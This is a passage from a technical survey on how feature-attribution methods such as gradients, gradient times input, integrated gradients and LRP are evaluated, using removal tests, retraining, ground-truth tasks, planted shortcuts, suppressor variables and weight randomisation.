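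A small area means the output fell early, so the method ranked influential features near the top. Researchers average the area over many inputs and usually compare it with the area for a random order. The area depends only on the order of the scores. Whether the scores add up to the output therefore doesn't affect the result, and squared and absolute derivatives of single pixels give identical results.

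The running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has only two features to remove. At (1, 4) the output is 6. Sensitivity analysis gives the scores (4, 1) and removes x₁ first, while gradient times input gives (2, 4) and removes x₂ first. The result depends on what replaces a removed feature:

| Removed first | Replacement values | Outputs recorded | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (sensitivity analysis) | (0, 0) | 6, 4, 0 | 3.5 |
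| x₂ (gradient times input) | (0, 0) | 6, 3, 0 | 3.0 |
| x₁ (sensitivity analysis) | (0, 3) | 6, 4, 3 | 4.25 |
| x₂ (gradient times input) | (0, 3) | 6, 5, 3 | 4.75 |

Gradient times input does better in the removal test if removed features are set to zero, and sensitivity analysis does better if they are replaced with a dataset average of (0, 3). The value of x₂ is 4, which is far from zero but close to its average of 3, so replacing it with the average changes the output little. Gradient times input compares the input with zero, which gives it an advantage in any test that removes features by setting them to zero. Anyone who replaces features with their averages should instead test the scores g_i·(x_i − average_i), where g_i is the derivative. Here these scores are (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first.

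### Digits, photographs and news posts

Montavon and colleagues illustrated the procedure in 2017 on a network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At each step they set the 4×4-pixel patch with the highest relevance to black. The classification score fell faster with deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon had helped develop, than with sensitivity analysis or simple Taylor decomposition. They presented this as one particular case and plotted the scores without reporting the areas under the curves.

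Removal tests that blacken pixels put sensitivity analysis at a disadvantage on MNIST, where the digits are white on a black background. A background pixel can have a large derivative because a white stroke there would turn the digit into another one. The derivative may be correct, but blackening a pixel that is already black has no effect, so the test counts against the method. Gradient times input avoids this problem if black has the value 0, because every black pixel then gets a score of 0.

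In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network has Learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues applied the test to photographs from three large datasets. They removed image regions in order of relevance and compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution. Deconvolution is another backward pass, which keeps only the positive signals at each ReLU. LRP performed best. Here too, the group included developers of the winning method.

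In the first removal test described here, Arras and colleagues used a network that correctly classified about 80 per cent of the newsgroup posts in its test set. They deleted a word by replacing the 300 numbers that represent it with zeros. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and always explained the network's output for the post's true topic.

One test deleted words from posts that the network had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring word. Accuracy fell much faster when words were ranked by sensitivity than when they were deleted in random order (averaged over ten runs), and faster still when they were ranked by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

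For posts that the network had classified wrongly, Arras and colleagues deleted words from the lowest score upwards to test whether those words had misled the network. Accuracy rose when the words were ranked by LRP. When they were ranked by sensitivity analysis, accuracy changed less than it did when random words were deleted. Arras and colleagues partly attribute this difference to sensitivity scores having no sign. The scores are squared derivatives, so the lowest ones mark words to which the output barely responds.

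The LRP rule in this experiment was close to gradient times input. The network had one layer of ReLU units, a pooling step that passes on only the largest value, and a linear output. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the simple LRP rule equals gradient times input in such piecewise linear networks. The version used here differs only in that it adds a small term to prevent division by zero and spreads each neuron's bias equally over its inputs. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing sensitivity analysis with gradient times input. Its test deletes words by setting them to zero, the same baseline that gradient times input uses.

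### Sensitivity-n

Pixel-flipping checks the order of the scores but not their values. Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i∈S} R_i = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

As the opening section described, they show that a method can satisfy this for every n only if the model behaves linearly. For other models, they measure how close a method comes by drawing random sets of n features, adding up the scores in each set, and computing the correlation between these sums and the actual changes in output. Repeating this for different n shows whether a method is better at predicting the effects of small or large removals.

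In the running example at (1, 4), the comparison looks like this:

| Features set to zero | Drop in output | Gradient times input | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| both | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Gradient times input correctly predicts the drop in output when both features are removed, but it only approximates the drop when one is removed. Scores found by removing one feature at a time, here 2 and 3, are exact for n = 1 by construction, but they add up to 5, while removing both features lowers the output by 6.

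Saturation reverses how the accuracy of gradient times input changes with n, the number of features deleted. In the earlier example with two redundant features, its scores of 0 are right for n = 1, since deleting either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, but wrong for n = 2, since deleting both changes it. The method does well at every n only where the network stays nearly linear from the input to zero.

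A correlation ignores the overall scale of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the result. But random sets have an advantage over pixel-flipping because they test every method on the same altered inputs. Pixel-flipping produces a different sequence of damaged images for each method, and the network's output may depend on the kind of damage.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

The main objection to removal tests is that the network was not trained on images with pixels removed, so its output may fall even if the removed pixels were unimportant. Removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves speckles if they are scattered and a hole if they are clustered, so two methods can get different results even if the pixels they rank highest matter equally.

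Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping the altered image as close as possible to the kind of data the network was trained on, which is hard to do with a fixed replacement value. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, raise the same problem for text, where deleting whole words can produce sentences that no one would write. Filling the gap with plausible content avoids this, but the result also depends on the model that supplies the content.

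Hooker, Erhan and colleagues answered the objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The altered test images then resemble the ones the new network was trained on. If its accuracy on them is low, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones lack.

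Plain gradients did no better than a random ranking in this test, and neither did integrated gradients. SmoothGrad did not beat random either, but two variants of it did: averaging the squared gradients of the noisy copies, and taking the variance of these gradients. The two successful scores are related, because for each pixel

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

In the sine-wave example of the previous section, the variance made up nearly all of this sum and was unrelated to the effect of a larger change. On photographs, ranking pixels by the variance alone beat a random ranking. The places where the gradient fluctuates must therefore overlap somewhat with the informative pixels, so the variance helps to find them, but the squared values still do not measure how much the output depends on each pixel.

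Retraining also means that ROAR measures which pixels hold information about the class that the others cannot replace, whereas an explanation is supposed to show which pixels the original network used. Suppose a network recognises cars only by the left wheel, and a heatmap correctly marks that wheel. Once the wheel is removed, a new network can learn to use the right wheel and lose no accuracy, so the correct heatmap fails the test. Similarly, if a method blanks out exactly the pixels of the car, the new network can learn to recognise the shape of the gap.

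Tests without retraining also have a weakness, because a heatmap can score well by reflecting general properties of photographs rather than the network under study. Srinivas and Fleuret showed this in their experiment with borrowed gradients.

### Zeroing tokens in language models

The early tests used small networks or image classifiers. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) report a removal test on current transformer architectures. Their attribution method, which gives the paper its name, starts from the direction that represents the target token at the output and passes it back through the network, holding parts of the computation fixed. They compared it with a plain gradient, gradient times input and several other methods.

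One removal test replaces token embeddings with zeros and tracks the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the area under the probability curve when the highest-ranked tokens are removed, so lower is better. Recovery is the area when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, so higher is better. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

The tasks were factual sentences to complete (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD v2.0) and the sentiment of short film reviews (IMDb). For the questions and reviews, they removed tokens only from the paragraph or review and left the instructions intact. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024:

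| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The random order does not score zero, so it serves as the baseline for the other methods. The plain gradient does better than random only on the factual sentences. Gradient times input does far better than random on the questions and about the same on the other two tasks. Even on the questions, its total is less than half that of integrated gradients, which needs many backward passes instead of one.

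Jantsch and colleagues repeated the test on five other models, from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though not on every task. With the results in the table, this gives 12 combinations of model and task. The gradient beat the random order in 3 of them, gradient times input in 8 and integrated gradients in 11. Gradient times input won 3 of its 8 by 0.2 points or less, and since all the results come from a single run, margins this small are weak evidence of a real difference.

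Gradient times input did better than the plain gradient in 9 of the 12 combinations. The difference was less clear in the deletion test by Liu and colleagues, where the gradient norm did better than gradient times input in 6 of 12 comparisons.

The gradient did worst on the questions with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where its total was −22.33. Keeping only the tokens with the highest gradients preserved the answer less well (35.49) than removing them did (57.82), so the tokens that mattered most for the answer must often have had low gradients. One possible cause is the normalisation at the start of each transformer layer. It divides a token's vector by its size, so the same small change has a larger effect on a short vector than on a long one. A ranking by gradient may then partly reflect the length of the embeddings, which is another form of the problem of units described in the section on sensitivity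 analysis.

Normalisation may also explain a second measurement. On 200 factual sentences, Jantsch and colleagues measured how far the scores were from summing to the target logit. The normalised gap was 1.01 for gradient times input, 0.73 for their own method and 6.59 for the gradient. Scores that summed to nearly zero, as Ali and colleagues' analysis of layer normalisation predicts, would give a gap of about 1. The gap measures conservation, which the removal test does not depend on.

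The design limits the conclusions in two ways. A vector of zeros is not the embedding of any token, and Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing may produce artefacts. Their method also explains a token's logit, while the test tracks its probability, which can change because a competing token's logit rises or falls. But their interest in their own method is less likely to have biased the comparison of gradients with a random order than the comparison of gradients with that method.

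### Comparing methods at equal numbers of retained words

Huang and Chan found a flaw in a soft version of the removal test, which uses the scores as probabilities instead of ranking the words. A word with score s_i, scaled to between 0 and 1, keeps its embedding with probability s_i and otherwise has it replaced with zeros. Sufficiency measures how close the model's predictions stay to the original when high-scoring words tend to be kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far they move when high-scoring words tend to be removed.

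A method with higher average scores keeps more words, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 21 for the plain gradient and 19 for gradient times input. Random scores also got the better result for sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.087 and 0.086. Judged by these results alone, random scores would seem to explain Llama better than its gradients do.

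To correct this, they raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of words. All methods then keep the same expected share of the text. The words keep their ranking, but the gaps between their scores change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

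With this correction, the gradient and gradient times input both beat random scores for sufficiency on all five datasets and on both of the main models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For comprehensiveness, each beat random in only 6 of the 10 combinations. The results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over the datasets, were similar:

| Score | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
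|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. They note that the methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remains. The scores therefore help somewhat in deciding what to keep, but they do not reliably identify a few words that would be enough for the prediction.

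Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on three classification tasks, in steps of 5 per cent of the tokens. Instead of the probability, they recorded how often the predicted class flipped. Deletion should cause many flips, while restoring the most important words first should leave few:

| Score | Llama 8B, deletion | Llama 8B, insertion | Mistral 7B, deletion | Mistral 7B, insertion |
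|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 |

Both gradient scores beat random scores in every column, and the plain gradient had the best insertion result of all the methods on Mistral. Most of the advantage in deletion came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. On film reviews with Llama, deleting the words with the highest gradients caused slightly fewer flips than deleting random words (0.168 against 0.177).

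These results are more favourable to the gradient than those of Jantsch and colleagues, although both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on reviews from the same collection. When only the highest-ranked words remained, the gradient did slightly worse than random in Jantsch and colleagues' study (84.58 against 85.93, where higher is better) but clearly better than random here (0.136 against 0.172, where lower is better). The groups used different selections of reviews and measured different outputs. A large change in probability can leave the predicted class the same, while a small one can change it if the top two classes were nearly tied. A finding that gradients are no better than random therefore applies to a particular combination of model, task and test.

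Deleting a word normally makes a transformer redistribute its attention among the remaining words. In another variant of the soft test, Huang and Chan prevented this by freezing the attention weights at their values for the original text. The gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value) then took the top three places for sufficiency on both models. The redistribution of attention probably accounts for some of the gap between gradient scores and the measured effects of removal. It is one way in which words interact, and a gradient taken at a single point cannot capture such interactions over a large change. However, freezing the weights also makes the model somewhat different from the one people use.

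How a method's settings are chosen can matter as much as the test. Grad-ELLM combines information from 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and Huang and Chan chose the number that did best for each dataset and model on the same measure they then used to compare methods. They ran most of the competing methods with default settings. Montavon and colleagues similarly suggest using pixel-flipping to choose among LRP rules when the standard ones give unsatisfactory heatmaps. This is a sensible way to find a selective heatmap, but a good pixel-flipping result is then independent evidence for the chosen rule only if it comes from inputs that were not used to choose it.

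## Tests with a known right answer

Removal tests can compare two rankings of features, but they can't establish that either is correct, because nobody knows which features the network used. Some researchers therefore build a task in which they control where the information that determines the answer appears. They train a network until it answers reliably, then check how much relevance an attribution method assigns to that location. Because the network receives intact inputs, the result doesn't depend on what replaces a deleted pixel or word. However, the test works only if the network solves the task in the way the designer intended.

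### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, used a task simple enough to work out by hand. The input is a sequence of number pairs. At two randomly chosen steps, a and b, the first number of the pair is n_a or n_b and the second is 0. At every other step, the first number is 0 and the second is a random distractor. For example, the sequence

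(0, 0.7), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.9), (0.8, 0)

contains the numbers 0.6 and 0.8, so the correct sum is 1.4. In another version of the task, the network has to subtract n_b from n_a, which means that it must remember which came first.

The networks were LSTMs with a single memory cell. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and uses gates to control what it keeps in memory. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks for each version on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the mean squared error was below 0.0001. They expected the relevance to follow the two numbers at steps a and b and to be zero at every other step.

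Gradient times input came very close to this. For addition, its scores had a correlation of more than 0.999 with each number, and 99.7 per cent of the relevance was at the two correct steps. For subtraction, the correlations were 0.98 and −0.99, and 98.3 per cent of the relevance was at the correct steps. Arras and colleagues also computed squared gradients, but left them out of the results because they performed poorly.

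Sensitivity analysis performs poorly here because it gives every step the same score, whatever the numbers are. A perfect adding network sums the first numbers of all the pairs, so its derivative with respect to each of them is 1, even at the distractor steps. In a sequence of 13 steps, the two correct ones receive 2/13 of the total score, or about 15 per cent. The scores correctly describe the effect of small changes, since writing 0.1 into any empty slot would raise the sum by 0.1. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the number in the slot, which recovers the numbers exactly. The test measures how well a method divides the output among the inputs, and zero naturally stands for "no number", so the conditions suit gradient times input very well.

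Removal, which sets one step at a time to zero and records the change in output, did worse than gradient times input on subtraction. Arras and colleagues found that it assigned only 25 per cent of the relevance to the two correct steps. They suspect that the networks became unreliable when a number was missing because they had always seen two in training.

Arras and colleagues regard the task as a minimum requirement. They also trained an LSTM to rate the sentiment of film reviews and deleted up to three words per sentence, starting with the most relevant. They scaled the scores so that a random order gets 0 and a ranking by the measured effect of removing each word gets 100. Gradient times input scored 66, squared gradients scored 35, and LRP with a rule designed for the LSTM's gates scored 97. A later account of the arithmetic task, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), warns that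 passing the subtraction test doesn't make a method suitable for every complex nonlinear task. The same LRP rule gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells.

### Finding the object that a question is about

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used a more realistic task. A program generated 10,000 pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, along with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because the program recorded which pixels belonged to which object, Arras and colleagues knew where the heatmap should be bright. For each of the 39,761 simple questions, it should be bright on a single object.

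The network processed the picture with convolutional layers and the question with an LSTM, and answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The study uses two measures of the heatmaps:

- Mass accuracy is the relevance inside the object divided by the relevance in the whole picture.
- Rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the object contains and gives the share that lie on it.

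These are the averages for the simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | Mass on the object | Rank accuracy for the object | Mass on the object, large objects only | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

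Both gradient scores located large objects well but put a lot of relevance elsewhere when the object was small. With the plain gradient, a third of the relevance lay on the background, which contains no information about the answer. Results also varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 for mass accuracy.

The gradient row does not exactly represent sensitivity analysis. Arras and colleagues tried plain and squared derivatives and ten ways of combining the colour channels, and reported the best result for each method. For mass accuracy, summing the squares across channels usually worked best, and this turns plain derivatives into sensitivity scores. Squaring can raise mass accuracy without improving the ranking of the pixels. If a pixel on the object has a derivative of 3 and three pixels outside it each have a derivative of 1, the object gets 3/6 of the relevance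 with absolute values and 9/12 with squares. Choosing the best variant on the test questions also makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

Preprocessing probably affects how well gradient times input performs. The pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1, so the grey background had values well above zero and could receive large scores. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the data would improve the method by bringing the background close to zero. Integrated gradients also depended heavily on the reference, with a mass accuracy of 0.71 when the reference was the average colour but only 0.27 when it was a black image, which is also the implicit reference of gradient times input.

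Shadows do not explain the low scores. An object's shadow lies outside the marked pixels, and the network could have used it to identify the object's shape. Arras and colleagues therefore evaluated the questions about colour separately, since only the object itself shows its colour. The gradient's mass accuracy stayed at 0.49, and that of gradient times input was 0.42.

This makes the heatmaps poor evidence of which parts of the image the network used for its answer. They may still correctly show the effects of small changes, as with the scores for the street in the scooter photograph, but the masks contain no information about such effects.

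### A digit beside an empty patch

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, examined this kind of misplaced relevance more closely. Their BlockMNIST images consist of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or bottom.

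Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and an 18-layer residual network, and both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel of the pattern block to zero changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. The gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks. When they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

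Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images contain the important features. In a simplified version of their data, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the rest are 0. The sum f(x) = x₁ + … + x₅ always has the correct sign. For the input with x₃ = 1, its derivatives are 1 for the first five numbers and 0 for the rest. Sensitivity analysis correctly ignores the five numbers that never matter, but it cannot show that x₃ decided this case. Shah and colleagues prove that gradients can behave like this in very wide networks with one hidden layer, even though such networks could compute functions whose gradients single out x₃.

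Gradient times input solves the simplified problem because it multiplies the four irrelevant derivatives by 0. This advantage does not carry over to BlockMNIST, where the pattern block has non-zero pixels. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient times input there, but integrated gradients and LRP also highlighted both blocks.

Leaked scores can also correctly reflect the effect of small changes, since drawing part of a digit in the pattern block could change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that someone who reads the heatmap as showing relevant regions would wrongly conclude that the network used the pattern.

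### Networks trained to resist small changes

Leakage disappeared in networks with adversarial training, in which developers slightly alter each training image to make the network fail and train it to give the right answer anyway. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit.

The simplified data suggest a reason. Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to 0.35. With x₃ = 1, the attacker can lower the sum of the first five numbers by 5·0.35 = 1.75, from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the class. A network can defend itself by ignoring small values:

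f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(x_i − 0.35) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.35)], for i from 1 to 5

The attacker can now lower x₃ to 0.65, but x₃ still contributes 0.30 and the attacker cannot make the other numbers contribute anything, so the output stays positive. At the original input, the derivative is 1 for x₃ and 0 for all the others, so sensitivity analysis identifies the right number. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained ordinary and robust networks on these data, with the attack limited to 0.35.

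To see whether the contrast extends to real images, they developed a test called DiffROAR, a variant of the remove-and-retrain procedure. It ranks the pixels by the size of their derivatives, trains one new network on images that keep only the top k per cent and another on images that keep only the bottom k per cent, and subtracts the accuracies:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent

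A random ranking scores 0 on average. The score depends only on the ranking, so this also tests sensitivity analysis directly, although the test has no planted answer.

For ordinary networks, the difference was positive for photographs of house numbers and close to that of a random ranking for pictures of clothes. For the residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when k was below about 40 per cent, which means that the pixels with small derivatives were more informative about the class than those with large ones. Multiplying each derivative by the sign of its input, which is closer to gradient times input, improved the result on CIFAR-10 when the images kept fewer than half of their pixels.

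Robust networks had positive differences on all four datasets. With 20 per cent of the pixels, the differences for three other common architectures were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. However, robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images. A gradient from a robust network also explains only that network, not the ordinary one it might replace. The test is of little use for images whose pixels all carry the same information, because no ranking can beat another.

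### Shortcuts planted in text

Developers often want to know whether a model has learned a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted such cues in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The cues were invented words, here called A, B and C, in one of these arrangements:

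- Single word: A means label 0 and B means label 1.
- Word in context: A and B have these meanings only if C also appears in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means label 0, and B before A means label 1.

They enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent with texts that contained a shortcut, then trained an LSTM and BERT, an early transformer, on the result. To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, they tested them on texts whose labels could be predicted only from the shortcut. The models classified at least 99.7 per cent of these correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50 per cent right, which is chance level.

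Precision is the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting one word for the single-word shortcut and two for the others. These are the results averaged over the three datasets:

| Model and score | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
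| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The gradient norm, which ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis, found the shortcuts almost perfectly in BERT. Gradient times input found the single decisive word less than half the time in BERT, but it was the better method in the LSTM. Using probabilities instead of logits made no difference.

Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Multiplying the gradient by the input may do so badly because of layer normalisation, which Ali and colleagues showed makes the positive and negative parts of the product nearly cancel. Averaging the signed derivatives over the embedding also did poorly on BERT, with a precision of about 0.4.

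The gradient norm has no sign, which is why critics had called it unsuitable, but the sign hardly matters in this task because the developer only needs to find the word. Its success does not extend to every transformer, however. In the removal tests by Jantsch and colleagues, gradient times input usually did better than the plain gradient. The shortcut results also come from a single training run per model, and the invented words are much stronger cues than most words in real text.

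### The suppressor problem

In all these tasks, the researchers regard a feature as important if it carries information about the correct answer. A suppressor variable does not fit this idea, because it says nothing about the answer by itself but helps a model to use another feature. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of a mark on someone's skin and x₂ is the brightness of the skin around it. Both depend on the lighting n, but only x₁ contains the signal s that a doctor cares about:

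x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

If s and n are independent, x₂ alone gives no information about s, but the best model is still f(x) = x₁ − x₂, because subtracting the lighting leaves exactly s. If the lighting has a variance of 9 and the signal a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone explains 10 per cent of the variation in s, and adding x₂ raises this to 100 per cent.

The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so sensitivity analysis gives both features a score of 1. With s = 1 and n = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1:

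| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Covariance with the signal s | 1 | 0 |

The scores from gradient times input add up to the output, but x₂ gets a large one. That score's negative sign might suggest that bright skin is evidence against the signal, although the two are unrelated. The x₂ scores cancel out over many inputs if the lighting varies around zero, but that doesn't help explain a single decision.

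*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies a more general version:

x = a·z + η, y = z

Here z is the class that the model must predict, a is the signal pattern, which shows how the class affects each feature, and η is noise. In the example, a = (1, 0). If the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c between the features, the best classifier has weights in the proportion 1 to −c·σ₁/σ₂. The ratio of the sensitivity scores is therefore

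R₂/R₁ = c²·σ₁²/σ₂²

x₂ gets a score of 0 if its noise is uncorrelated with the noise in x₁, but it can outrank x₁, the informative feature, if the correlation is strong. For example, if x₂ records only half the lighting (x₂ = n/2), the best model is x₁ − 2x₂, which gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 4.

### Information in the data or use by the model

The suppressor paper evaluates explanations using a data-driven definition of importance, which requires a feature to be statistically associated with the target. By this standard, any nonzero score for x₂ is an error. The term "signal pattern" goes back to Haufe and colleagues (2014), who had raised the problem for linear models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) turned the problem into a benchmark. The concern is reasonable if a researcher uses a model to learn about the world. For example,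 a neuroscientist who saw that x₂ scored highest on a brain map might conclude that this region responds to the stimulus, when it only records noise that the model subtracts.

The opposing view is that the score correctly describes what the model does. If a faulty sensor raises x₂ by 1, the output falls by 1, and a developer should know that. Arras and colleagues take a similar position in the 2019 paper on recurrent networks, though not in reply to the suppressor argument. They want an explanation to reflect only the model's "point of view" on one input, without using the distribution of the data.

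Neither of the two gradient methods can meet the data-driven standard. In another dataset, x₁ and x₂ could be independent and the target could be their difference. The best model would again be x₁ − x₂, so every input would get the same scores as before, but x₂ would now be associated with the target. A method that receives only the model and one input can't give x₂ a zero for one dataset and a non-zero score for the other. It would need the training data, for example to calculate how each feature varies with the output. A non-zero score for a suppressor is therefore a mistake only if someone takes it as evidence of an association.

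The problem also affects photographs. In *Feature salience* (2026), researchers added a translucent watermark to pictures of cats and dogs. In one dataset it appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so the model could use it as a shortcut. In another it appeared on half of each, so it did not help to tell them apart but could act as a suppressor. In a third setting, the model saw no watermarks until the test, when they were an unfamiliar disturbance. The paper concludes that explanations depend more on how salient a feature is than on how informative it is. A bright watermark in a heatmap therefore does not prove that the model uses it as evidence for the class. But a model trained on the balanced data may still have to compensate for the watermark's effect on the pixels beneath it, and a score that reflects this would correctly describe the model.

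### What the designer planted and what the model learned

A planted cue provides a known right answer only if the model relies on it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a model could ignore a cue that perfectly predicts the label if other features work as well. The paper therefore first reassigns the labels so that the original features no longer predict them, then adds a new feature in a known part of the input. High accuracy after these changes implies that the model uses the new feature.

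The checks by Bastings and colleagues support the same conclusion for a single word, but they are weaker for the shortcuts with two words. In the ordered pair, the word that comes first determines the label, so a model could classify every test text correctly by finding that word and ignoring the other. Every test text for the word in context contains C, so a model can reach 100 per cent accuracy without checking for it. The gradient norm's precision of about 0.5 on the LSTM could therefore partly reflect a model that relies mainly on one of the two words. But Bastings and colleagues made this less likely by inserting one of the words alone into some of the original training texts without changing the labels, which penalises a model that reacts to that word by itself.

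A direct check would be to delete C from the test texts and see whether the predictions change. This resembles the removal tests, but it avoids their main weakness if the model has seen texts with only one of the words during training. Shah and colleagues made a similar check when they blanked out the pattern block, which is why their result is convincing. But this check showed only that the networks did not need the pattern. When they moved the digit to the bottom, the accuracy of a network trained with digits at the top fell from 100 to about 55 per cent, barely above chance. The network had learned to rely on the digit's position as well as its shape, which a heatmap cannot show even if it correctly highlights the digit.

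## Tests that alter the weights or the input

Researchers know the correct explanation only for tasks they have built themselves. Other tests work on any trained network, because they check how a heatmap responds to a change in the weights or the input. Replacing the weights with random numbers should change the heatmap, since it is supposed to explain that particular network. A small change to the input that barely affects the output should arguably barely affect the heatmap. The plain gradient does well on the weight test and badly on the input test, and noise may partly explain both results.

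### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no neural network or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its output closely resembles some of the heatmaps used to explain image classifiers. A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird can therefore look convincing without containing any information about the classifier.

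Their main test is called cascading randomisation:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the heatmap still is to the original.

A variant, independent randomisation, scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on each layer. The experiments used Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs that was scrambled in 17 blocks, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

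They measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, the variation and the pattern of small patches
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two heatmaps

All four similarity measures are close to 0 between a gradient heatmap and random noise. The absolute rank correlation for the gradient also applies to sensitivity scores, because squaring the gradient keeps the order of its absolute values.

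The plain gradient passed, because its heatmaps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when all the network's weights were randomized.

The bird was still recognisable in the gradient times input heatmaps after several blocks of weights had been randomised. The heatmaps also still resembled the originals as measured by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and edge histograms. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

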